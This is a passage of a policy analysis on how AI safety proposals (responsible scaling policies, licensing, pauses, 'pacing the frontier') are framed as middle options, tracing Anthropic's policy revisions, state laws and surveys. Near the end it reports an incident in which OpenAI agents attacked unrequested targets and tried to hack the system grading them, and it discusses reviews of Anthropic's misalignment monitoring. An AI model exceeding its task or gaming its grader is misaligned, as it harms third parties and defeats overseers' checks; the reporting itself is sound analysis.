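METR says it made the edits after feedback from readers, but it gives a specific reason only for the new paragraph about regulation. Some readers worried that METR would seem to recommend RSPs as a good substitute for regulation. They also worried that it would seem to present conditional pauses as a good substitute for an immediate pause, even if the world could achieve such a pause globally and reliably. METR gives no specific reason for dropping "middle ground", so the edit isn't evidence that it came to think the phrase misleading.

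Both versions mention the same two camps, but "middle ground" places the policy between other options, whereas "broad appeal" describes who might accept it. Someone who has never thought about moratoriums learns from "middle ground" that RSPs are milder than something else. If extremeness aversion works for policies as it does for cameras, "middle ground" should be more persuasive to people without a settled view. It might also annoy supporters of a moratorium, who may not like having their position treated as an extreme. We can't tell from the texts alone whether either wording changed anyone's mind, but a researcher could test this by showing each wording to half of a sample.

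In October METR also made its main argument conditional, saying that RSPs should halt development when dangerous capabilities appear and allow it otherwise, "if the evaluations are sufficiently accurate!" Much of the disagreement about RSPs is about that condition.

### Agreeing on when to stop

In October 2023, Holden Karnofsky, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argued in detail that RSPs were a "robustly good compromise." He put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI at between 10% and 90% if developers built very advanced AI soon and in roughly the current way. If the decision had been his alone, he would have immediately paused both the training of larger models and the production of advanced chips worldwide. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

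Karnofsky doubted that he could build a large coalition for that pause, and he worried that campaigning for it might produce a badly designed "partial pause" instead. Some people found the risks far-fetched. Others expected researchers to solve the problems in time, or cared more about keeping the United States ahead of other countries. But they could all agree that certain test results would justify stopping. Agreeing on those results would not rule out others, so the coalition could add further conditions later.

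People who disagree about the danger can accept the same condition. Suppose a worried person thinks there is an 80% chance that the next model will be dangerous, and an unworried person thinks there is a 2% chance. Both believe that a test would catch three-quarters of dangerous models and that the developer would stop whenever it did. The policy then lowers the worried person's estimate of the chance that a dangerous model gets through from 80% to 20% (80% × 25%). The unworried person's estimate falls from 2% to 0.5%, and that person will accept the policy as long as false alarms are rare.

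Both can reasonably prefer this policy to no policy, which is a legitimate argument for it. But the worried person still expects a one-in-five chance of a dangerous model getting through, and the unworried person's support doesn't reduce that chance. Even a policy with broad support can be inadequate, depending on how likely danger is, how often the test misses it, and whether the developer actually stops.

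Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, argued that responsible scaling policies (RSPs) were "pauses done right". He welcomed pause campaigns for building public support but thought they lacked a definite policy. He reasoned that anyone who wants a pause presumably has a condition in mind for ending it, and could campaign for companies to write that condition into their RSPs. In his view, people with no such condition want a permanent stop, which he considered unrealistic at the time.

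So in the same autumn, one supporter presented RSPs as a compromise with people who opposed a pause, and another presented them as the best kind of pause. Hubinger doesn't suggest that the right answer lies halfway between two camps, but he doesn't mention a difference in the burden of proof. An immediate pause stops development until someone shows that it is safe to resume, while an RSP lets it continue until a test shows that it is dangerous or the developer can't make whatever safety case its policy requires. The two policies can lead to opposite decisions when the evidence is unclear, as it often is for a new kind of model.

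Paul Christiano, whom METR credits with much of the thinking behind RSPs, thought they could reduce the risk about tenfold. He also thought they would make effective regulation more likely, and said he would otherwise have had serious reservations about them. He believed a lasting, global and well-enforced pause would reduce the risk further, but would have major downsides and be very difficult politically. A tenfold reduction would lower Karnofsky's range to between 1% and 9%. Someone who believed those numbers could support RSPs enthusiastically and still think much more was needed.

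### What a middle position might cost

Critics told Karnofsky that RSPs could use up scarce political will. Britain was about to host an international summit on AI safety, and its government wanted to show that it was doing something serious. The critics argued that if companies offered it a mild policy, the result could be weaker than if safety advocates had united behind a strict one. They also objected to building regulation around a policy that let companies continue until someone found evidence of danger.

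Karnofsky had already partly answered this. Where political support for going further than companies want is strong, he expected governments to treat the companies' own rules as a minimum. Where support is weak, he thought including conditional pauses in industry standards would be a major benefit. This answer takes the level of political support as given, but the critics feared that RSPs would lower it.

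Later events don't settle the disagreement. Such frameworks became a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act, according to GovAI. METR had hoped that RSPs would provide practice for regulation, and to that extent it was right. It had also expected outsiders to seek higher standards than developers set for themselves, but the American state laws look more like a minimum based on what leading companies already did. This could be because RSPs reduced the demand for stricter rules, or because there was never enough demand to pass them.

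Anthropic's own lobbying is similarly mixed evidence, since a company can use its voluntary policy to support one law and still resist another. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, quotes Dario Amodei as saying that the company played a key role in SB 53 and argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. But Mowshowitz also discusses a leaked Anthropic draft of a federal bill, which he considered not clearly better than passing nothing because it would have overridden so much state law.

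The second worry was that people would mistake a middle position for a sufficient one. Karnofsky proposed that supporters say openly that RSPs were not enough, and he, Christiano and METR all did so. The proposal is reasonable, but legislators may never read the essays containing these warnings. They are more likely to hear the name "responsible scaling policy", which critics thought implied that the problem was under control.

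A middle position could make this mistake easier to make. Someone who can't judge a test for biological weapons can still see that a policy is milder than a moratorium and stricter than nothing. A policy's position between the extremes can be a sensible guide when the available options reflect what informed people want, but it is a poor one here because the two camps disagreed about a fact. If advanced AI is as dangerous as the first camp believed, a policy halfway between the camps could fail as badly as no policy.

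A third possible drawback is that a moderate position pushes a stricter one to the edge of the debate, which Simon Lermen named the "reasonable moderate effect" in November 2025. It is the radical flank effect seen from the radicals' side. The loss-aversion example from earlier in the report shows how it might work. When the light policy (2 points of safety) and the strict one (8) are the only options, each scores −6. Adding the middle policy, which scores −6, lowers both to −9. The strict policy, though unchanged, goes from tied for first to 3 points behind the middle one.

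The range effect would not produce this result. An immediate pause is the strictest option whether or not anyone has proposed RSPs, so its apparent position on the scale should not change. If Lermen is right about AI policy, an experiment that added RSPs to a choice between no rules and a pause should show that the pause lost support to the RSPs and also lost ground against no rules. A loss to the RSPs alone could mean only that some people had found a policy closer to their views.

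There are two good replies to Lermen's objection. First, if a pause had no chance of passing in 2023, RSPs didn't prevent one, though they may have drawn away some of the attention the idea needed to gain support. Second, RSPs may have made the idea of a pause more respectable, since an AI company that adopted one had to accept in writing that some capabilities would justify stopping. Karnofsky thought the most valuable step was getting agreement that the world should prepare for a pause at all. If he was right, a moderate policy could bring a stricter one closer to the centre of the debate.

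### What became of the promise to pause

That second reply depends on companies keeping their promise to stop. In version 1.0 of its policy, Anthropic committed to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its models' capabilities outpaced the safety procedures it had set for them.

The next few versions kept the commitment but changed how the company would decide when it applied. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), version 2.0 of October 2024 allowed six months between comprehensive assessments instead of three. A model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help no longer triggered stronger safeguards automatically and instead led to more testing and faster preparation. Version 2.0 also replaced tests chosen in advance with a requirement that Anthropic argue that a model was far from a dangerous threshold. This gave Anthropic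 more discretion but also moved some of the burden of proof onto the company, as critics of RSPs had wanted.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The same update narrowed one of those safeguards by no longer requiring Anthropic's security standard to protect against sophisticated insiders.

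Version 3.0, from February 2026, was a complete rewrite. It separated what Anthropic planned to do itself from what it recommended for the whole industry. Anthropic's commitments to delay now depend on what competitors are doing. The first three rows of this table summarise the commitments in version 3.4, and the fourth describes a situation those commitments don't cover.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
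|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
| All competitors with such models, or close to having them, have strong safety measures | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it does |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
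| Competitors are close behind and have weak safeguards | No commitment to delay |

People who fear an AI race worry most about the fourth situation. In version 3.1, Anthropic added that it might pause in cases its commitments don't cover. In version 3.4, it says it would "strongly consider" doing so, which leaves the decision open.

Anthropic's reason for the change is a collective action problem. If one careful company stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful company can no longer do safety research and benefit the public. METR anticipated this in 2023 and suggested that an RSP could let a developer continue in some scenarios if competitors posed an unacceptable risk and the developer had exhausted other ways of preventing it, including intensive campaigning for regulation. The developer would then have to tell its employees,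 its board and the authorities that its scaling was no longer safe.

Version 3.4 has some of the same protections. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must both approve the risk report if the company justifies going ahead largely because other companies' models make its own contribution to the risk relatively small. If Anthropic makes this argument when risk across the industry is high, the report must also describe what the company did to encourage regulation. But METR proposed an exception to a general promise to stop, and version 3.4 contains no such promise.

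Karnofsky, who had since joined Anthropic, led the work on the new version after pushing for the change for about a year. He pointed out that earlier versions had warned that Anthropic might revise key commitments if competitors did not make similar ones, but he accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had committed to pausing even if competitors did not. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, later listed the new policy among his criticisms of the company because it abandoned unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

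Flexibility may be justified, but it weakens the original compromise. In 2023 supporters of a moratorium could accept an RSP because it included a promise to stop, and sceptics could accept it because development would continue until there was evidence of danger. The sceptics still have what they were offered, but the promise to stop may no longer apply during a race.

Under its scaling policy, Anthropic now promises regular public risk reports, and it must get an outside review of any heavily redacted report on a model past its threshold for automated AI research. Version 3.2 gave the trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers, and version 3.4 requires the company to disclose when it has redacted a public report. The policy has become stricter about disclosure and laxer about stopping, so where it sits relative to other policies depends on which of these a person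 cares about.

"Middle ground" would still be accurate in a narrow sense, because version 3.4 is stricter than no policy and milder than a moratorium. But it would also be accurate if Anthropic removed every remaining commitment to delay and kept only the reports, so the label gives very little information about what the policy requires.

### Reaching a threshold

Under Anthropic's current policy, one way for AI to meet the threshold for automated AI research is to plausibly double the rate of progress, so that one year brings as much improvement as two years would have before. In Anthropic's example, the effective scale of training normally grows ninefold in a year, so it would grow about 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year at double speed.

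The July 2026 revision clarified that Anthropic does not count the threshold as met if AI tools are greatly speeding up research but other factors are slowing it down enough to keep overall progress steady. Anthropic argues that such progress may well stay steady rather than accelerate. Someone mainly worried about how much research AI can do without people might reasonably want the threshold to apply anyway.

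According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic announced in a 10 November 2026 filing for its planned stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself.

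Under version 3.4, meeting the threshold doesn't automatically lead to a pause. The company's own plan calls for ambitious security research, comprehensive monitoring of its AI development, alignment assessments, and risk reports with outside review. Yet Anthropic adopted the pause on general releases that Eadicicco reported later that month. A company can do more than its policy requires, so the loss of a formal promise doesn't prove it will never stop. But outsiders can hold a company to a promise more easily than to a voluntary decision it can reverse. A pause on general release also doesn't necessarily stop a company from training more capable models and using them internally.

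Outside reviewers have started to examine whether the safeguards work. In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page risk report that raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". According to a blog post about the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in the coverage of one of its automated safety filters.

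In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, in which Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher level of risk. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have assumed, based on examples left out of the public version.

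Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions during that process.

If the risk is low mainly because the models are limited, it could rise as they improve, even if the safeguards stay the same. METR had much more access to non-public data for a second assessment, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But it found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, about four months before Anthropic announced that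 the threshold had been met.

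## Pauses, licensing and pacing in a changing set of proposals

While Anthropic was loosening its promise to pause, proposals for what governments should require were changing too. Licensing began as a moderate idea but soon looked unrealistic in Washington. By late 2026, something close to it had returned under another name, and the chief executive of an AI company was arguing for it.

### Licensing beside a six-month pause

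The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published the open letter for a six-month pause in March 2023, just after OpenAI released GPT-4. No leading company paused. In May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed to a Senate subcommittee an agency that would license AI development above a certain level of capability and revoke the licences of companies that broke safety standards. An IBM executive at the same hearing wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. A third witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, had signed the pause letter. A senator at the hearing could easily have seen licensing as the moderate choice between a pause and regulating only particular uses.

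Licensing later lost support, even though campaigners kept calling for a pause, a stricter proposal, throughout this period. In 2024 Trevor Levin, who works on AI policy, described an agency for licensing training runs as outside Washington's Overton window, the range of policies that people take seriously in public debate at a given time. He also thought it procedurally very complicated, which would count against it whatever the alternatives were. In May 2025 Altman himself told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI.

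A proposal can become more extreme as technology advances, even if nobody edits it or adds a rival proposal. In March 2023, a pause on training models above GPT-4's level would have delayed only the next generation and left every released product alone. By late 2026, the same words would forbid companies to train any model near the frontier. Leicht similarly argued in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025) that a movement organised around a pause at GPT-4's level, or a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, would already have had an unworkable demand.

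In a 2023 online debate, participants who all thought AI was dangerous also disagreed about what a pause was, whether one was possible, and whether it would help. One participant distinguished a conditional pause, which starts when a test reveals danger, from an unconditional temporary pause and a permanent one. The temporary pause was milder than the permanent one, but this participant thought it was clearly worse than the conditional pause, which the early scaling policies promised.

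### California's two bills

California's Senate Bill 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 FLOP to train. It would have required developers to have a written safety protocol, a way to shut a model down and an annual outside audit, and it would have let the state sue them if a violation led to severe harm. The legislature passed the bill in 2024 despite opposition from several large AI companies, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, but doesn't require audits or a way to shut models down.

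The sequence looks like a contrast effect, in which the stricter bill made the lighter one seem reasonable, but any one of several other explanations could account for it.

- SB 53 asked less of companies. Much of it matched what the leading developers already did, and Anthropic endorsed it.
- The same state senator, Scott Wiener, wrote both bills. He could drop the parts that had attracted the most opposition, which is learning from a defeat and does not require anyone to perceive strictness differently.
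- Newsom had asked a group of academics for advice after the veto, and in June 2025 they recommended transparency rules much like those in SB 53.
- Congress had considered blocking state AI laws in 2025, until the Senate voted 99–1 to drop the idea. Leicht credits popular opposition, voiced by figures such as Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn. State politicians therefore had fresh evidence that voters wanted some regulation.

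Newsom's stated reason for vetoing SB 1047 does little to explain why he later signed SB 53. He objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, which might give the public a false sense of security, and that it applied regardless of whether a model was used in a risky setting. SB 53 also applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Either he gave that objection less weight the second time or he had a different main reason for the veto.

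It is also debatable whether SB 1047 was the strict option. In 2026, one safety advocate called it a moderate, light-touch bill of the sort that was supposed to win companies over. On that view, California rejected the compromise and then passed a weaker bill.

Other states have since gone further than SB 53 in some respects. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to the trade publication The Paypers, whereas California allows 15 days. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes an Illinois law of July 2026 as the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Annual audits were also a requirement in SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024.

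Contrast does not obviously predict that. If legislators were comparing each new bill with SB 1047, an audit requirement should still have reminded them of the bill that failed. A ratchet fits better, because an audit was a smaller step once some states had passed transparency laws. Growing worry about AI fits equally well. Comparing the states, which CSIS describes as "laboratories of democracy", is a poor way to test for contrast because Illinois legislators could read the news from California.

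### From pausing to pacing

In June 2026, Amodei wrote that transparency laws were not enough and that AI needed rigorous testing, as cars, aircraft and drugs do. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he wanted the release of models that failed high safety standards to be "blocked or reversed". Anthropic took the same position in its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, although it had supported the state transparency laws.

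The word "pacing" spread the next month. On 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories, who soon numbered more than 1,200, included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They wanted to be able to slow AI down if necessary (Fortune, 2026). People who wanted an immediate pause could sign this, as could people who hoped nobody would ever use the tools.

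According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman told reporters that slowing down was "in everyone's interest" and that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording. The article also noted that company founders and chief scientists were joining a campaign for a slowdown that AI sceptics, academics and local opponents of data centres had led.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that Anthropic had always sought "a middle way" between not building AI and building it recklessly fast. That had meant investing in safety and competing on it, but he now thought it also required improving models more slowly. The two extremes had not changed, but the policy he placed between them had become stricter.

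His plan had three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, and governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Within a day or so, Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised evaluators the same access (Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*).

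The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, followed on 29 September. Amodei notes that it encouraged similar steps on evaluators across the industry. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general, whereas Sanders and Casar use the word in its usual, much narrower sense. A voter who hears that one party has an accord on superintelligence and that two politicians want to ban it could easily think they are talking about the same thing.

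### Speed limits and what they would do

Amodei's second essay, in November, was more specific. After rejecting a pause, he proposed legislation on risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing in general. It would let the government block a model's public release, or its internal training or use, if the model posed an unacceptable risk. He wanted federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas, and he opposed weakening companies' liability for harm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with him on both points but considers Anthropic's idea of good safety practice "woefully inadequate".

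Under licensing, a developer has to wait for permission, whereas if the agency only has a power to block models, the developer can go ahead unless the agency acts. A slow or understaffed agency would therefore hold models back under licensing but let them through under a power to block. But if testing is mandatory and the agency can forbid training as well as release, the two policies are much closer to each other than either is to SB 53. Amodei was asking for much of what Levin, two years earlier, had thought Washington would not take seriously.

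Pacing has no agreed meaning. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, contrasts it with a pause, which he thinks would stop progress only until it resumed in a worse position. Pacing would let governments choose a speed and change it. But he complains that "no one knows what that means", so opponents can attack its supporters for things they do not want, and supporters can promise benefits it would never bring. He distinguishes limits on inputs such as computing power, safety standards that a developer must meet before continuing, and direct limits on how much progress is allowed at a time. If nobody works out the details, he expects politicians to choose something blunter, such as shutting down a lab or two.

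*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had already defined pacing as controlling when AI above a given capability is developed in a given place. This definition allows for a pause, and a temporary pause is the first of the paper's four options because it is the simplest to enforce. The government could impose one by requiring companies to spend all their computing power on serving customers.

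Their second option would let research resume within limits. A company might have to spend 70% of its computing power on outside customers and 25% on safety work that it publishes, leaving 5% for everything else. The third would restrict AI research to older models, perhaps those that finished training at least nine months ago. The fourth would set a maximum level of risk, as judged by outside assessors. They consider this the best system if governments could run it well, and give the example of a 1% limit on existential risk per month. That limit is less strict than it sounds, because a company that reached it every month for a year would run a risk of about 11% (1 − 0.99^12).

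Amodei's speed limit resembles the third option, with a shorter wait. He suggests that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones, and Anthropic will voluntarily try a 14-day wait. These proposals are all lengths of time, so the range effect is easy to see. If the options are no wait, 14 days and 75 days (the midpoint of Amodei's suggestion), the 75-day wait is the strictest, at 100% of the range. Adding the nine-month wait moves it to about 28%.

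A waiting period would cause the same delay regardless of which other proposals it is compared with. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. For a 14-day wait, the estimates are about two and four weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Anthropic had delayed a training run. Lifland estimates that this six-week delay had an effect of only two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates it. All these estimates are medians from a model with wide uncertainty.

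### Who sees which policy in the middle

Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate a slowdown with China. If the negotiations failed, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing to China. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and he wants the car to stop. He had taken Amodei's first essay as a proposal to slow to 50 km/h, but revised that to 85 after reading about the 14 days.

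The table shows three menus that real participants in the debate have had in front of them.

| Menu | Lighter | Middle | Stricter | Who might see it this way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate hearing, May 2023 | Rules for particular uses of AI | Licensing | Six-month pause | A senator comparing ideas from the witnesses and the pause letter |
| Federal proposals, late 2026 | White House Accord | Amodei's speed limit and power to block models | Sanders–Casar ban and pause | A member of Congress looking for a bill to support |
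| Proposals to slow AI, late 2026 | Amodei's speed limit | Temporary pause on AI research | Permanent ban on superintelligence | Someone who already thinks AI must slow down |

A temporary pause is the strictest option in the first set of proposals and the middle option in the last. Other readers have different alternatives in mind. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues for "sensible, light-touch" rules, which are moderate if the alternatives are no rules and the new state laws. Häggström would presumably consider them almost the same as no rules.

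*Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, a post that disputes much of Leicht's reasoning, reports his argument that a pause appeals only to the more radical wings of both parties and will not be popular among centrist politicians. If so, the strictest AI policy attracts people from both ends of the usual left–right scale. A centrist might then dislike a pause because of who supports it, without considering how strict it is, and might dislike a milder proposal from the same people for the same reason.

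### Whether radical proposals hurt their allies

Levin argued in 2024 that AI safety advocates relied too heavily on the idea that a bold demand can shift the Overton window in their direction. A bold demand can also make its backers and their allies look unreasonable. He thought this was a particular danger with busy policymakers, who have to judge a proposal quickly and do so partly by its backers' credibility and by how many other people agree. A modest proposal that passes, however, is hard to reverse and makes the next request smaller.

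His evidence was mostly what he had seen in Washington, where the more effective groups seemed to him to look for small wins. The farm lobby, for example, makes friends with everybody and receives tens of billions of dollars in subsidies every year. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report information about frontier models, which gave officials an office and legal powers they could later expand.

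Levin also regularly heard people mention "bombing datacenters", a reference to a 2023 *Time* article in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, called for governments to be willing to destroy rogue data centres by airstrike. Sometimes the contrast seemed to make a milder idea sound more reasonable. Often, though, people cited it as a sign that safety advocates wanted crazy things or did not understand politics. Levin's impression was that this association had a stronger effect than the contrast.

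Another advocate replied that radical ideas did not put policymakers off. This advocate had asked roughly 20 to 40 policymakers from outside AI safety circles questions such as what annoyed them about meetings, and none complained that visitors' ideas were too radical. The closest complaint was about groups that did not understand why something could not happen, for instance because a particular committee had to approve it. Many policymakers were curious about the more speculative dangers. The advocate thought that the pause letter, Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google and even Yudkowsky's article had helped. The advocate also warned that opponents of regulation have an incentive to call almost any rule radical.

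A third participant, with long experience in Washington, disputed that small requests work best, arguing that Congress passes few bills and those that pass tend to be very large. But the participant also noted that many small proposals become law by being added to large bills that Congress has to pass.

Levin accepted that people can support a radical idea without being rude or badly informed, but he thought that the more radical the idea, the better they had to explain it. He also distinguished warnings from demands. Hinton drew attention to the danger by resigning, but he didn't call for anything drastic, so his success is weak evidence of how people would receive a demand for a pause. Levin was unsure whether the pause letter had helped or hurt.

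The conversations with policymakers are useful evidence about how to behave in a meeting, but weaker evidence about how to influence the people in it. Someone who thinks an idea is absurd may refuse the meeting and so never appear in the sample. A congressional aide might also enjoy a discussion of AI takeover but then trust the visitor less on everything else, and asking what makes a meeting annoying would not reveal that.

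President Trump revoked Biden's order, Levin's best example, in January 2025. That small win was easier to reverse than Levin expected, although the government's AI testing institute survived under a new name. Levin wanted systematic studies instead of selected cases. The flank experiments come closest to this, and they found that radical demands had no detectable effect on support for a separate moderate group. But they measured the reactions of the public, and Levin was worried about legislators and their staff.

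Leicht makes a related argument about mass movements. He accepts research suggesting that radicals can help moderates when people see the two as clearly distinct, but he doubts that this would happen in AI safety, where the same funders may support both. Opponents could then use the protesters' worst moments against the policy experts. He also worries that a funded movement could make existing public support look less genuine. He attributes the Senate's 99–1 vote to senators' belief that the opposition was genuine, and thinks they might have dismissed it if they could have traced it to a funded campaign. He prefers narrower groups with their own causes, such as Encode, which combines youth advocacy with work on child safety.

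The advocate who defended SB 1047 as moderate draws the opposite lesson from its failure. The advocate argues that if companies fight even a light-touch bill, moderation gains campaigners nothing, and they should make a pause politically plausible even if they finally choose another policy. That inference is reasonable from the veto alone, but it is harder to maintain after SB 53 and the laws in New York and Illinois, unless those laws are too weak to count, which has to be judged from their contents.

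The two sides may disagree less than they seem to, because they are thinking of different audiences. A radical demand could persuade the public that AI is a serious issue, yet lead a Senate committee to refuse to meet its supporters. Levin also conceded that if there is no time to build on small wins, a small chance of a sufficient policy may be better than a good chance of an insufficient one. The dispute is therefore partly about how soon dangerous AI will arrive, and studying framing cannot settle that question.

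### What else changed

Licensing was a fringe idea in 2024, and in 2026 an AI executive asked for legal speed limits. The timing suggests that the radicals did not cause this shift. Campaigners had been asking for a pause since March 2023, and Amodei knew of the idea and rejected it, so their proposal cannot easily explain a change of mind in the summer of 2026. The Sanders–Casar bill could not have made the July statement look moderate, because it came two months later.

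Amodei gives other reasons. He thinks slowing down "made little sense" in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so he believes an extra year or two of research would be valuable. He also says that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it is helping to build its successors. In June, Amodei had already written in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models, which could hardly program four years earlier, now produced most of the leading companies' code.

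His second reason is an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, including the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to hack the system grading them. Nobody was hurt, but he fears that a similar swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz reports that many people became far more alarmed as the details emerged. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* describes the hack as the key event that ended a period of optimism among researchers. Mowshowitz was writing after the July statement, so some of that alarm came too late to explain the statement, but it may well explain why the idea kept gaining support.

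People do not always know, or admit, why they change their minds, and the companies also have commercial reasons to favour pacing. In *Frontier Overhangs*, Thompson (2026) allows that the companies may be sincere but points out that a slower frontier would give them time to deal with the gaps that rapid progress has opened. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive proposed slowing down, and he objects to letting the industry set its own pace. A company in the lead could favour pacing even if nobody had proposed a pause.

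Separating these causes would require comparing similar states with and without a pause campaign. Suppose support for licensing rose by 15 points in a state where campaigners demanded a pause, and by 12 points in a similar state where they did not. The better models and the hack reached both states, so at most 3 of the 15 points could be due to the campaign. No such comparison is available, because news of a pause proposal reaches every state and campaigners choose to work where they expect to do well.

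One participant in the 2023 debate on pausing expected demands for regulation to grow as AI improved, and thought that ideas then considered absurd might become mainstream, especially if advocates pushed for them. Later events have broadly fit that prediction, but we can't tell from them how much of the change came from improvements in AI and how much from advocacy.

Elections are a further complication. Trump's victory in 2024 brought in a government hostile to Biden's AI rules, which helps explain why licensing looked hopeless in 2025. But the same administration was restricting the deployment of some models by June 2026 and signed the accord that September. A change of government can't explain that reversal, but the prospect of facing worried voters in the November midterms might.

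## What surveys on AI policy can and cannot show about the middle option

Pollsters can make a halt to AI development look popular or unpopular by changing what they ask people to compare it with. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely American voters, includes three questions about a halt.

| Question | Support for stopping |
|---|---|
| Agree or disagree: companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can show they can control it | 82% |
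| Choose: bar systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe, or have no regulation | 63% |
| Choose: the same ban, or mandatory safety standards | 21% |

The first question is about a slightly different policy. The other two are about the same temporary ban, a form of conditional pause, but support for the ban differs by 42 points because the alternative is different in each.

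That isn't a compromise effect, because none of these questions has a third option. Someone who likes standards best, the ban second and no regulation least will choose the ban when the alternative is no regulation and reject it when the alternative is standards, without changing her mind.

### One policy at a time

When people judge policies one at a time, they can support all of them. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) used answers from 1,099 American adults to the 2023 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. They rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

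| Statement | Average |
|---|---|
| "I support government regulation that slows down AI development" | 4.90 |
| "I support public campaigns to slow down AI development" | 4.88 |
| "I oppose government regulation that slows down AI development" | 3.40 |
| "I support banning the development of artificial general intelligence that is smarter than humans" | 4.66 |
| Support for a global ban on data centres large enough to train such AI | 4.64 |
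| Support for a global ban on developing sentience in robots or AIs | 4.82 |

Bullock and colleagues chose this format to capture mixed preferences and avoid forcing people to take one stance. After reversing the "oppose" item, they got an average of 4.79 for slowing AI down and 4.71 for bans. People who favoured one tended to favour the other, with a correlation of 0.64. So a ban was almost as popular as a slowdown, but we can't tell how many people would choose it over a slowdown.

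People's tendency to agree with statements regardless of content also affects answers in this format. Someone who answered consistently would give two scores that add up to 8, such as 5 for a statement supporting a regulation and 3 for a statement opposing it. The average scores add up to 8.3, which suggests a slight tendency of this kind.

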